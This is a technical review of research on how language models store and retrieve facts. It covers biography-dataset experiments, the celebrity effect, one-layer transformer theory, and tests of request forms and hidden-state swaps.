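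Causal tracing has given similar results in other models. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced them in Gemma-2-2B, where the feed-forward parts stood out from attention most clearly in layers 3 to 10. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) applied the method to a two-layer toy transformer and found that the first feed-forward part mattered more than the second.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the information from the name to the answer. In the sentence "Beats Music is owned by", the model has to predict "Apple" at the word "by". They found three steps:

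1. The early feed-forward parts add many related attributes to the hidden state at the end of "Beats Music". Switching off ten consecutive layers of them removed about 88% of the related words that the researchers could read from that state. Switching off attention at the same token removed less than 30%.
2. Information about what the sentence asks for, here the owner, reaches the last word.
3. In later layers, attention from the last word picks the right attribute out of the state at the name. In 68.2% of the queries, the strongest word in at least one of these attention updates was the model's final answer.

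The closest counterpart to the name probe is in *Fact Finding* (2023), in which Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B, a model trained on ordinary text, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. The first two layers gather the parts of the name at its last token, which is necessary because "Jordan" alone could refer to many people. The feed-forward parts of the next five layers then turn the combined name into a state from which a linear classifier can read the sport, with about 90% accuracy by layer 6. Accuracy dropped only slightly when the model received only the athlete's name.

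The same general account fits the bioS models trained on varied biographies, in which the name is enough to bring up a person's attributes and a linear classifier can read them. *How do language models learn facts?* also treats small models trained on such biographies as using the mechanism found in larger ones. But the studies by Geva and colleagues and Google DeepMind included only facts that the model already recalled correctly, so they describe how successful recall works and can't show how many other facts a web-trained model has memorized without attaching them to a name. The biography experiments help fill this gap because the researchers know every fact in the training data.

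More recent work suggests that the lookup at the name is less orderly. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested 2,000 facts in each of two models with about 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They searched for the smallest set of layers that had to process the name for the model to answer correctly. On average, the name needed no further processing after about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen. Replacing the name's state from that point on with another entity's made the model fail more than 99% of the time, so the model needed that state to answer correctly.

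The finished state alone was often not enough. When Hochman and colleagues kept it but replaced the earlier states, Llama failed on 44.5% of the facts and Qwen on 56.1%. They also found a second set of layers that could produce the answer for more than 80% of the facts, although the models may not use it in normal operation. A name can therefore bring up a fact reliably even though no single layer stores it. The researchers suggest that this redundancy could explain why the best layers for editing a fact are often not the ones that tracing identifies.

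### Does attachment to the name make a fact extractable?

Allen-Zhu and Li describe three things as equivalent: varied training text, attributes stored almost entirely on the name, and facts that fine-tuning can extract. They changed the biographies and kept the model and the length of training the same, so the variety must have caused both the higher probe scores and the better answers. But the link between the probe scores and the answers is a correlation across models trained on different datasets. They did not test whether attaching a fact more strongly to a name, with everything else fixed, makes it easier to extract.

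The correlation is also not very surprising, because the name probe closely resembles the extraction test. Both give the model a name, use a small amount of training on half the people to teach it to produce an attribute, and score it on the other half. The main differences are that the extraction test uses a full question and its fine-tuning can change more of the network. The position probe provides more independent evidence, since it uses the biographies themselves and can show how readability changes as more facts appear.

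The equivalence is too strong if taken literally. In mixed training, a model can learn to answer most questions about held-out people even when each person has only one fixed biography, so varied text is not always necessary. The equivalence fits best when the model sees questions only after pretraining.

Some later experiments intervene inside the network. The Google DeepMind team replaced the part of the hidden state that their probe used to read an athlete's sport. This changed the model's answer, so in that model the information at the name contributes to the answer. *How do language models learn facts?* reports that a new model learns biographies faster if it is given the attention patterns of a trained model, which put more weight on names.

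Neither experiment tests the models that fail. A simple test would be to take a model trained on one fixed text per person, give it the opening of Hartwick's biography with someone else's name, and see whether it still continues with "Durham, NC". If it did, the model could not be relying on the name to recall the city. Repeating this with a changed birth date or phrase would show which parts of the text the model was using instead.

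Attachment to the name is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Jang and colleagues could remove or restore a model's ability to retrieve a fact by swapping its internal state just before the answer, without changing the parameters that store the fact.

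## How well-documented people help the others

Five varied biographies per person made nearly every fact in bioS extractable. But in real text, a few people have encyclopedia entries, interviews and obituaries, while most appear in only one or two documents. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether varied text about some people also makes facts about the others extractable.

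### The celebrity experiment

The researchers added a second set of 100,000 invented people to the pretraining data, none with the same full name as anyone in the first set. Each person in this celebrity group has five biographies, each with different wording and sentence order. The original 100,000 people keep one biography apiece, with its six sentences shuffled once. After pretraining the model on all the biographies, the researchers trained it on questions about the celebrities only, then tested it on questions about the people with one biography.

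Adding celebrities to the pretraining data raised mean accuracy on the less-documented people from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies did not change. When everyone had five varied biographies, the model scored 96.6%. Varying other people's biographies therefore gave most of the improvement that varying a person's own biographies could give.

The effect also appeared in bioR, a dataset of biographies of about 50 words written by a Llama model with 30 billion parameters. The researchers left the order of the facts to the model, which often added invented details such as hobbies and promotions, and they discarded any biography that left out one of the six attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li used a larger network for this text, with 302 million parameters. Adding celebrities, each with five Llama-written biographies, raised accuracy on the other people from 10.0% to 76.3%. Accuracy reached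 82.2% when full names replaced the pronouns in both groups' biographies.

The celebrities could help in pretraining, by changing how the model stores everyone's facts, or in fine-tuning, by providing better practice questions. To check, Allen-Zhu and Li also fine-tuned the model on half of the people with one biography each and tested it on the other half. The results hardly changed, so the celebrities must have helped mostly in pretraining.

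The probes support this because they test the pretrained model before it is trained on any questions. When the data includes celebrities, the position probe recovers the attributes of people with one biography from earlier points in the text, and the name probe recovers more of these attributes from the name alone. The model has attached these people's facts to their names, much as it does when they have varied biographies.

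A plausible reason is that the model uses the same parameters for everyone. The celebrities' varied biographies force it to learn to look up facts by name. It can then store Marisol Dean Hartwick's birth city the same way, even though her single biography would also have let it rely on her birth date.

### When the two groups' texts differ

In the main experiment, a biography doesn't indicate which group the person belongs to, because a non-celebrity's single shuffled biography has the same format as each of a celebrity's five. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried versions in which the two groups' formats differed.

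In one version, the people with one biography had their facts in the usual fixed order, while the celebrities' facts were still in random order. Adding the celebrities helped less than before, even though the fixed order had been the better format without them (9.7% against 4.4%). The gain was also smaller in another version, where the single biographies repeated the full name in every sentence and the celebrities' biographies gave it only once.

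A difference in format lets the model treat the groups differently. Only one in 30 randomly ordered biographies begins with the birth date followed by the birth city. If training draws all 600,000 biographies equally often, about 86% of those that begin this way belong to people with one biography. So when a biography begins this way, the model has good evidence after two sentences that the usual order will continue and that it can safely use the earlier facts as keys. A repeated full name reveals the group even sooner.

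The remaining control replaced the celebrities with ordinary text. Half of the training sequences came from bioR, with one biography per person, and half from WikiBook, a 16-gigabyte collection of books and English Wikipedia articles previously used to train BERT. The model's English improved, but it still had trouble extracting facts about the invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that only celebrity data "of similar form" really helps.

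That conclusion may be too narrow. Wikipedia contains many biographies, but few of them would have appeared in training more than once. If the run was as long as the other bioR experiments, the WikiBook half came to about 3.7 billion tokens, or roughly one pass over 16 gigabytes of text. The invented celebrities' facts, by contrast, appeared hundreds of times. The control therefore removed both the similar format and the well-memorized people, and either change could explain the result.

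Less repetition alone is unlikely to explain why adding the celebrities improved extraction. They supply 500,000 of the 600,000 biographies, so with the same number of training steps as before, each single bioS biography would appear about 90 times instead of 540. (Allen-Zhu and Li put the celebrities' share of pretraining at one sixth, apparently a slip for five sixths.) WikiBook also halved the number of repetitions, and extraction remained poor, though the celebrities reduced repetition further than WikiBook did.

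### A theory of one-layer transformers

A mathematical theory of one-layer transformers describes conditions under which a model trained on questions about well-documented subjects learns to answer questions about the rest. The theory covers both pretraining and fine-tuning on simplified data.

Each pretraining text consists of irrelevant context, a subject, a relation phrase and an answer. Hartwick's whole name would be one token, "grew up in" another, and "Durham, NC" a third. The R relation phrases all have the same meaning. A frequent fact appears with K of them, chosen at random, and a rare fact appears with only one. A question is the subject followed by a special question token that never appears in pretraining.

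The network has one attention layer, which mixes the tokens' vectors into a single vector x, and one feed-forward layer with m neurons for every possible output token. The score of output token i is

(λ/m) · Σₖ max(0, wᵢₖ · x),

where wᵢₖ contains the learned weights of neuron k and λ is a fixed scale. The network predicts the token with the highest score.

The proof assumes that the token vectors are orthogonal, so the vectors for any two subjects have no similarity. This requires at least one dimension per token, which would mean more than 100,000 dimensions for the people in bioS, compared with 768 in Allen-Zhu and Li's smaller model. The proof also assumes that the initial weights are small and random, that m grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of facts, and that pretraining uses three learning rates in turn.

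Under these conditions, pretraining brings the loss close to the lowest value that the data allow. Fine-tuning then uses questions about n of the frequent facts. If n exceeds R by a large enough constant factor, the theorem limits the share of wrong answers about all the other facts, both frequent and rare:

error ≤ R · exp(−nK² / (2R²)).

The theorem also describes when fine-tuning fails. The quantity nK/R is the average number of fine-tuning facts that appeared with a given phrase in pretraining. If it is below a certain constant, a substantial share of the answers can stay wrong even though the model has stored the facts. With 49 phrases and five phrases per fact, the average is below one when fine-tuning covers fewer than ten facts.

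In the proof, the network learns during pretraining that Hartwick's name precedes "grew up in", and that her name and this phrase together precede "Durham, NC". It gives the name and the phrase similar attention when it predicts the city, so the neurons for "Durham, NC" learn to respond to her name as well as the phrase.

When the question token follows her name, the model now gives a high score to both "Durham, NC", because of the name, and "grew up in", which usually comes next. If the phrase scores higher, the model answers the question with "grew up in".

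Fine-tuning fixes this by teaching the model not to produce relation phrases after the question token. Every question about someone whose biography used "grew up in" lowers that phrase's score, and the change applies to everyone because the question token is always the same. Hartwick's city then has the highest score, although the model never trained on a question about her. If none of the fine-tuning facts had appeared with "grew up in", the phrase would keep its high score and the model would still get the question about Hartwick wrong.

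Fine-tuning therefore has to cover the phrases but not necessarily the people. Frequent facts are efficient because each covers K phrases. The exponential in the bound comes from the chance that some phrase appears with fewer than half as many fine-tuning facts as expected.

Most of the weight change is in the direction of the question token, which helps explain why low-rank methods such as LoRA can work. Too much fine-tuning is harmful because the question token becomes biased toward the particular answers in the fine-tuning set.

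Simulations agree with these predictions. With 30 phrases, accuracy on facts outside the fine-tuning set was 38% after fine-tuning on 10 facts, 91% after 20 and 100% after 40. Rank-1 updates did just as well as full ones. A 12-layer GPT-2 trained on the same kind of data showed the same trends, with more phrases per fact raising accuracy and a larger total stock of phrases lowering it. The simulations multiplied the training weight of rare facts by K, so that a rare fact counted as much as a frequent one. (Uneven frequency also changes the speed of learning, as a later section describes.)

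Huang and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, prove a related result for a different task. The prompt gives several subjects with their answers, and the model must infer the relation and apply it to a new subject. The facts are already in the feed-forward part when fine-tuning begins. The number of fine-tuning samples needed grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the number of stored facts. Fine-tuning can thus need few samples relative to the number of facts when they are already stored in a usable form.

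### Does the theory explain the celebrity effect?

The theorem reproduces the observed result. Fine-tuning on facts that appeared in several wordings lets the model answer questions about facts that appeared in only one, and more wordings per frequent fact make this easier. But the theorem seems to explain a different failure from the one that was fixed by including celebrities in the training data.

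bioS has 49 templates for the birth city. Without celebrities, each person has one of them, and fine-tuning covers 50,000 people. Setting R = 49, K = 1 and n = 50,000 in the theorem's formula gives an error of at most 0.15%, so the model should answer almost every question about held-out people. But Allen-Zhu and Li's models got nearly all of the birth cities wrong. This doesn't refute the theorem, because a bioS network doesn't meet its assumptions, but a shortage of covered phrases is unlikely to have caused the failure.

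The more likely explanation is that the theory leaves out several features of the bioS data. Each subject has only one fact, so there is no birth date that could serve as a key to the birth city, and no sentence order to vary. Each name is a single token, so the network doesn't have to combine "Marisol", "Dean" and "Hartwick". Each subject also has its own answer, whereas about 500 people in bioS share each birth city. With these simplifications, pretraining attaches every fact to its subject, including the rare facts, whether or not the data contain frequent ones.

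In bioS, that attachment is the step that fails, and including celebrities in the pretraining data improves it. In the theorem, the frequent facts have their effect during fine-tuning instead. A theory of the celebrity effect would need to include at least two facts per person and some text in which earlier facts predict later ones. It might also need a network with more than one layer that can combine the parts of a name before looking up facts.

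The theory may still explain well those failures in which the model has attached a fact to the name but does not respond properly to a new kind of request. The next section covers these failures and a similar transfer from facts presented to a model in several forms of request.

### From invented celebrities to real ones

Allen-Zhu and Li write that the bioR result "strongly suggests that this phenomenon also occurs in real-world scenarios". The bioR text is closer to real biographies than the templates are. But the same Llama model wrote both groups' biographies from the same set of prompts, so their formats match almost as well as they do in bioS.

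Real documents match much less well. A famous chemist may have a long encyclopedia article, while a little-known one has three lines on a department's website. That difference is bigger than a fixed sentence order or a repeated name, both of which reduced the benefit but did not remove it. However, the famous chemist may also have a short entry on a department's website, in the same format as everyone else's. Some transfer between real people therefore seems likely, but the rise from 10.0% to 76.3% is a poor guide to its size.

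The experiment also had as many celebrities as other people, and the model memorized everyone's facts. On the web, many facts about obscure people may never be memorized. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that rare facts often remain unknown to models and are hard to teach even with substantial fine-tuning. This is compatible with a celebrity effect, which could help only with facts the model has stored.

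The closest evidence from real models comes from experiments that varied the fine-tuning questions. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on either the better-known or the lesser-known half of the facts in three sets of questions. Accuracy was higher with the better-known half, by 7% on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), 6% on PopQA and 4% on EntityQuestions. Fine-tuning on that half alone also did as well as using the whole set. In a smaller test accompanying the one-layer theory, Llama-3.2-1B answered 26.4% of questions about capitals correctly after fine-tuning on places with many Wikipedia page views, and 20.9% after fine-tuning on places with few.

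Ghosal and colleagues explain this with their own theory of a one-layer model. They define a fact's salience as the score that the subject alone gives to the correct answer. When salience is low, fine-tuning can reduce the loss by shifting attention from the subject to the words that indicate the type of answer. The model then gives a generic reply, such as "actor" for any occupation question, even for people whose occupations it has stored. Fine-tuning on high-salience facts shifts attention back toward the subject.

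This finding seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's, since their results hardly depended on whether the fine-tuning questions were about celebrities. The amount of pretraining may explain the difference. In simulations with a few very common subjects and many rare ones, Ghosal and colleagues found that the advantage of fine-tuning on popular facts shrank as pretraining continued. The biography models trained for far longer on each fact than a web model does, so even facts about people with one biography may have been salient enough to fine-tune on by the time fine-tuning began.

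## Whether the fact or the way of asking is missing

When a bioS model fails a question, it may not have linked the fact to the person's name, or it may have made the link but be unable to use it to answer that kind of question. Varied biographies could help with either problem, because they make other facts less reliable as keys and express each fact in many wordings.

In October 2026, Jang and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST separated the two explanations by teaching models how to respond to requests before teaching them the facts. They mainly used 2,000 invented country-capital pairs rather than biographies, but also tested birth years, founders of organizations, currencies and populations. Their models had already been pretrained on ordinary text. Most results come from Pythia-410M, with checks on Pythia-1.4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B.

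### Learning the request before the fact

The first stage trains two models on 1,000 of the capitals. The statement-only model trains only on sentences like "The capital of A is B." The five-form model trains on the same capitals in five request forms: the statement, "Capital of A: B.", a question with its answer, a short dialogue, and "Name the capital of A: B." Both models train on the same number of tokens.

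In the second stage, both models learn the other 1,000 capitals from identical text. Each new fact is stated as "The capital of X is Y." among sentences from Wikipedia, and each model is trained on it about eleven times. Any difference in how the models retrieve the new capitals must come from the first stage.

The researchers tested 300 of the new capitals and averaged the results over eight training runs.

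| Request | Statement-only model | Five-form model |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

The two models learned the facts about equally well, but the statement-only model, unlike the other, could not give them in the list form "- Capital of X:", which was not in either model's training data. Even when the researchers made the second stage, which trained the model on the facts, four times longer, the statement-only model scored 0.0% on the list form in every run.

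The gap also appeared in the other models, although its size varied. Without the five-form training, list accuracy was 4.0% in Pythia-1.4B, 4.8% in Llama and 60.3% in Qwen. With it, all three reached 99.7%. Qwen had probably learned more about such lists in its original pretraining. When Pythia-410M learned five kinds of fact together, list accuracy rose from 0.1% to 98.9% for founders and from 34.4% to 98.2% for birth years.

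What the model learns about requests does not depend on the facts used to teach it. In one version, the first stage paired every country with another country's capital, and the model later gave 63.9% of the new capitals correctly in the list form. After a first stage about currencies, it gave 90.0% correctly. These texts used fewer request forms than the five-form text and differed from it in length, so the lower scores do not isolate how much the wrong answers hurt performance.

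However, the skill is narrower than "knowing how to retrieve a fact". The list form is one of the trained forms with a dash in front. The five-form model did poorly on "X's capital is" and "X capital:", which share no pair of neighboring tokens with any form from the first stage.

The last few words of the request matter most. Changing "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised the statement-only model's accuracy from 0.0% to 94.8%. Across sixteen requests, its average accuracy rose with the number of final tokens that matched the training sentence, from 2% for one token to 42% for two, 59% for three and 97% for four.

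In another version, the statement-only model saw some of the new capitals in all five forms during the second stage, which improved its accuracy on capitals that it had seen only as statements. With 1% of the capitals, or ten countries, shown in all five forms, accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 50.8%. List accuracy was 12.2% with 1%, 38.1% with 5% and 74.4% with 20%. Giving 5% of the capitals in reworded statements instead left list accuracy at 0.3%, so varied wording was no substitute for practice with similar requests.

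### Changing the state just before the answer

Because the end of the request matters so much, Jang and colleagues looked at the hidden state at its last token, which the model uses to predict the first token of the answer. They ran the statement-only model on "- Capital of X:" and, in an early layer, replaced this state with the one from "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. Neither replacing the state at the country's name nor inserting a random state of the same size had any effect.

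The replacement state can come from a different country. A state from a statement about another country's capital gave 95.1%, and one from a statement about a currency gave 94.6%. The swap therefore does not supply the answer but seems to enable the model to retrieve it from the country's name. This fits the finding that later layers in web-trained models collect the attribute from the name.

Part of the effect comes from the last word. At the input to the first layer, the swap is the same as changing the colon to "is", and even a state from "The weather today is" restored 73.4% of the answers in the fifth layer. In the seventh layer, that state restored only 1.8%, while states from sentences about other countries still restored at least 70%, so by then the useful state contains more than the last word.

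Much of the difference lies along a single direction. The researchers used two prompt forms that don't mention capitals, "The value of X is" and "The value of X:", and subtracted the average state after the second from the average state after the first. Adding the result to the state in the list form raised accuracy from 0.0% to 92.1%.

The researchers also shifted the statement-only model's state during the second stage of training. The model read the same sentences as before, but just before each answer, the researchers moved its state toward the one that another form of request would produce. They calculated these shifts from other facts and tested the model without them.

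| Model and facts | No shift | Random shift | Shift toward a request form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, capitals | 2.4% | 10.0% | 94.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B, capitals | 26.6% | 33.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, capitals | 48.2% | 72.2% | 99.3% |
| Pythia-410M, birth years | 24.6% | 44.5% | 98.3% |

These scores are for requests like "The capital of X:", which the researchers had not used to calculate the shifts. The requests they did use also end in a colon, so the test shows transfer only between similar requests. Even so, the state in which the models learned a fact determined how they could later retrieve it, although they had read the same sentences in every condition.

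### Two different failures

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the bioS failures to the model using earlier facts, such as the birth date, as keys to later ones. This can't explain the failure with the capitals, because in "The capital of X is Y" the country's name is the only text that identifies the fact, and only the word "is" separates it from the answer. The models also retrieved the capitals just as well after 30 tokens of unrelated text, so they weren't relying on what came before the sentence. The list form still failed even though the fact was attached to the name.

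A lack of practice with questions can't explain the main bioS failure either, since the same fine-tuning worked well when the biographies varied. Saito and colleagues found further evidence of this. Their models trained on questions and biographies together and still did worse on birthdays that came later in the text.

The two accounts therefore describe separate failures, and a model can have either or both. In one, the name doesn't lead the model to retrieve the fact. In the other, the name can do this, but the request doesn't put the model in the right state to use the fact.

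The order of training does not seem decisive. Jang and colleagues taught the request forms first, while Wu and colleagues taught them last and still recovered most of the facts. After memorization, their model assigned almost no probability to the answer when given the name without the meaningless token that stood for the relation. Fine-tuning on natural questions raised the similarity between the state after that token and the states after related wordings it had not trained on from 0.58 to 0.71 (the maximum is 1), while similarity to unrelated wordings stayed at 0.50. In the five-form model, the states after a statement and a list entry also stayed similar.

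The one-layer theory in the previous section, from Xu and Chen's *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025), is also about the second failure, because its subjects have no other facts that could act as keys.

Some remedies could address either failure. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) corrupted random tokens in the training text, much as Saito and colleagues did. On four sets of questions about documents, this raised the average accuracy of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 17.6% to 27.7% without new wordings. Pulivarthi and colleagues argue that the corruption stops the model from relying on the exact preceding text, as the storage explanation would predict. But the wrong tokens also disturb the model's state just before the answer, and in Qwen, shifting that state at random was enough to raise accuracy from 48.2% to 72.2%. Corrupting only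 distant tokens, or only the last few before the answer, would help show which effect matters more.

### When the request doesn't name the attribute

The bioS questions and the requests for capitals all specify which attribute to recall. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) stud
ies requests that leave this out. Given "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," a model has to infer from the examples that a country comes next, then recall Greece.

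In one experiment, a two-layer transformer was trained from scratch on 256 artificial subjects with eight attributes each. In the pretraining text, each subject's name was followed by 80 filler tokens, whose pattern indicated the type of attribute, and then the attribute itself. The model learned the facts but scored close to zero on lists of examples without filler. After fine-tuning on lists for half of the subjects, it could also complete lists for the other half. Fine-tuning on lists with one to five filler tokens before each attribute also worked, so the fine-tuning format didn't have to match the test format exactly.

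Vasudeva and colleagues explain this as a new way of accessing facts that the model has already stored. They support it with a construction for a simpler, one-layer network, which gives each possible answer v the score

score(v) = [v is of the wanted type] + [v belongs to the subject] − 1,

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Greece scores 1 for the Parthenon, while Italy, which is a country but the wrong one, scores 0. One attention head computes the first bracket and another computes the second. In pretraining, the first head finds the type from a word that names it. Fine-tuning teaches it to use the example answers instead, and the second head's table of subjects and attributes can stay as it was. The proof assumes that every attribute value appears in fine-tuning, which can happen with relatively few subjects because many share the same values.

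This pretraining text avoids the problem of fixed biographies because the name comes before every attribute and the attributes appear in random order, much as in the bioS versions with full names and shuffled sentences. If a model fails to use the examples, it has therefore probably stored the facts but can't retrieve them.

But how a model stores facts can also affect how easily it learns a new way of accessing them. When Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned the one-layer network on 32 subjects, it did worse on the remaining subjects if it had been pretrained on 2,048 subjects instead of 256, although both versions had recalled the facts perfectly before fine-tuning. The two heads had less distinct roles in the network pretrained on 2,048 subjects.

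Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, found a related pattern for real facts in eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They assigned an arbitrary word to each answer, such as "crab" to Europe and "zebra" to Asia, then fine-tuned the models to give "crab" for Paris and tested whether they would also give "crab" for Munich. Across 70 relations, success correlated strongly with how well a linear probe could read the original answers from the names before fine-tuning (0.87 to 0.92 within each model). The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for recall accuracy, the numbers of subjects and answers, and how common the subjects were. Fine-tuning can therefore generalize better for some facts than for others that the model recalls equally well.

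### How to tell the failures apart

The distinction between storing a fact and responding to a request may be less sharp in large models. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo 3 7B in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all formats drew on one stored fact, a model that could give the fact in one format should also give it in any other format it could already handle. This prediction failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test.

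In other models, Elhelo and colleagues searched for small sets of neurons and attention heads that mattered for one fact in one format. For countries' official languages in OLMo 2 7B, switching off such a set reduced accuracy by 29% to 89% in its own format, but by at most 8% for the same fact in other formats. They designed the search to find separate sets, so the result doesn't rule out some shared storage. The state swaps suggest some sharing, because a capital learned only from statements became available in the list form without changing the parameters.

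For the biographies, a researcher could run a quick test without further training. They could take a bioS model trained on one fixed biography per person and give it the prompt "Marisol Dean Hartwick grew up in", which keeps the phrase from her biography but leaves out her birth date. If the model continued with "Durham, NC", her name would be enough to retrieve the city, and the form of the question would be the problem. A wrong answer would suggest that the link to her name was missing, but the unfamiliar order could also be the cause, since the model would never have seen a biography begin with the birth city.

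A fuller experiment would combine the two designs. Models would first train on other people's biographies, with or without questions. They would then all train on the same new biographies, with each person's sentences either in a fixed order or shuffled several times. If the only problem is the way of asking, early practice with questions should help in both cases. If fixed biographies also prevent the model from linking facts to names, early practice should help much more with the shuffled ones. The experiment would also need the name probe, because results from mixed training suggest that questions can change how a model stores facts from biographies, and early practice might do the same.

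## Repetitions with other models, templates and LLM-written text

Most of the results so far come from small GPT-2 networks trained only on bioS, in which every sentence follows a template. Other researchers have redesigned the templates, replaced them with text written by a language model, or used different networks. Varied text has helped in nearly all of these experiments, but some of the newer datasets are less tightly controlled than bioS, which makes them harder to interpret.

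### Biographies written by a Llama model

Allen-Zhu and Li made bioR by giving a Llama model each person's attributes in sentences drawn from a set of templates, and regenerating any biography that left out an attribute. The model used to generate the biographies seems to matter little, since larger models and Llama 2 gave similar results.

Samples in the paper show that Llama added many details to the facts in its prompts. The prompt about Nicole Kevin Pratt said that she studied management at Haverford College and worked for Procter & Gamble. Llama made her a vice president who joined the company in 2000 and has a husband and three children. It made Hunter Bennett Kenny, born in 2033, an intern in the office of Senator Chuck Schumer. The order of the facts also varies, as Pratt's biography begins with her employer and Kenny's with his major and university.

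Llama also changed some of the facts. According to the prompts, Pratt worked in Cincinnati and Johnathan Charles Wade worked in Northbrook, but Llama wrote that they live there. Wade's biography names the right city, but a reader couldn't tell from it where he worked. Llama also changed "Baltimore, MD" to "Baltimore, Maryland", although the scoring accepts only exact matches.

Allen-Zhu and Li used a larger network for bioR and trained it for longer.

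| | bioS | bioR |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length of a biography | 73.0 tokens | 72.3 tokens |
| Network | 124 million parameters | 302 million parameters |
| Training steps | 80,000 | 150,000 |
| Passes over the data, one biography per person | about 540 | about 1,000 |
| Accuracy on held-out people, mixed training | 86.6% | 77.7% |
| Accuracy on held-out people, questions after pretraining | 9.7% | 10.0% |

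In mixed training, accuracy was nine percentage points lower on bioR. The bioR text is probably harder than this gap suggests, because the bioR network had more than twice as many parameters and trained for nearly twice as many steps.

When the questions came after pretraining, the two datasets gave almost the same poor result. This is useful to know because bioR already varies a great deal from person to person, in wording and in the order of the facts. But each person still has only one biography, which the model sees about 1,000 times. Natural-sounding text therefore does not cure the failure by itself, and neither did a network of 682 million parameters trained for 1,350 passes over bioR. Accuracy rose when Llama wrote several biographies of each person, as it had with bioS, and the position probe could then read attributes from earlier points in the text. (Adding well-documented people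 to the data also helped, as an earlier section described.)

### Templates redesigned for measurement

With templates, researchers know exactly where each attribute begins, how often it occurs and how well a model could guess it. Some of this is harder to determine in text written by Llama. A model that had stored all six of Pratt's attributes would still have to predict her husband and three children, so its loss on her biography would combine loss from the attributes with loss from the rest of the text.

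In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet and colleagues kept the templates but redesigned them. They wanted to measure a model's knowledge many times during training, and fine-tuning it on questions each time would have taken too much computation. Instead, they made every sentence work like a question by giving the person's full name, then words that identify the kind of fact, and only then the value, as in "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics." A model that had learned everyone's facts could predict every value perfectly. They could therefore compare the trained model's loss on the values with the no-knowledge baseline, which is the loss of a model that has learned how common each value is but nothing about individuals.

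They used a language model to help write 25 templates for each attribute and checked by hand that the name and the kind of fact came first. Each person has 20 templates for training and five for testing. The split differs from person to person, so the network learns every template but never sees a person's test sentences during training. If it predicts "Statistics" after a test sentence about Zhu, it can't be repeating a sentence from his training biographies.

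Each time a person appears in training, the program generates a new biography by choosing one of 20 templates for each attribute and shuffling the sentences. This allows about 46 billion different biographies per person, so the network is almost never trained on the same one twice.

Two smaller changes fix problems in bioS. A person's location no longer depends on the employer, so the network cannot infer one from the other. The program also inserts names and values after splitting the text into tokens, which prevents a year and the full stop after it from merging into a single token.

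The main weakness of this design is that it doesn't test the model on actual questions. Zucchet and colleagues use accuracy on the values as a proxy for question accuracy after fine-tuning. That is reasonable for text this varied, but the experiments with invented capitals in the previous section showed that a model can readily give a fact when prompted one way and fail to give it when prompted another.

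Zucchet and colleagues also tested which kinds of variation mattered by removing the shuffling and reducing the number of templates available for each person. Shuffling was crucial, and the model also needed some variety in wording. They kept the total number of templates in the dataset fixed, so the experiment does not show whether 25 templates per attribute is more than enough.

Shuffling was also important in bioS, where five sentence orders helped more than five wordings. Its importance here is surprising, though, because these biographies repeat the full name in every sentence, and in bioS that could largely replace shuffling. With two wordings per person, a fixed order and the full name in every sentence, the bioS position probe identified the university, major and employer more than 99% of the time from its first position. Only work city, at 66.2%, was still hard to identify that early.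 Shuffling may have mattered more in the later study because the two studies used different measures and training schedules.

### Documents about invented events

Biographies are only one kind of text. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FICTIONALQA*, used GPT-4o to write about invented events in the styles of ordinary web pages. The pipeline has five stages:

1. GPT-4o writes 100 short premises for events, each built around a given year and some random words. The prompt tells it to avoid science fiction.
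2. It expands each premise into a fact sheet listing people, places, dates and causes.
3. From each fact sheet it writes 15 documents, namely five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts.
4. It writes five questions about each document, or 7,500 in all.
5. It tries to answer each question with and without the document.

The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the document. After removing duplicates, they had 3,036.

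They then trained existing Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% web text. With 50% or 100% invented documents, the models seemed only to memorize the documents word for word. At 5%, the models also became better at predicting related documents they had not been trained on, at least early in training.

To test knowledge of the facts, the researchers made the questions multiple-choice, with four options each. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents covering two thirds of the events and held out everything about the rest.

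| Questions about | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Events absent from the training documents | 30.5% | 43.4% |

The model improved by 13.4 percentage points on events it was trained on and by 12.9 points on events it wasn't. Chance could easily produce a half-point difference with this many questions, so nearly all the improvement must have come from something other than learning those facts.

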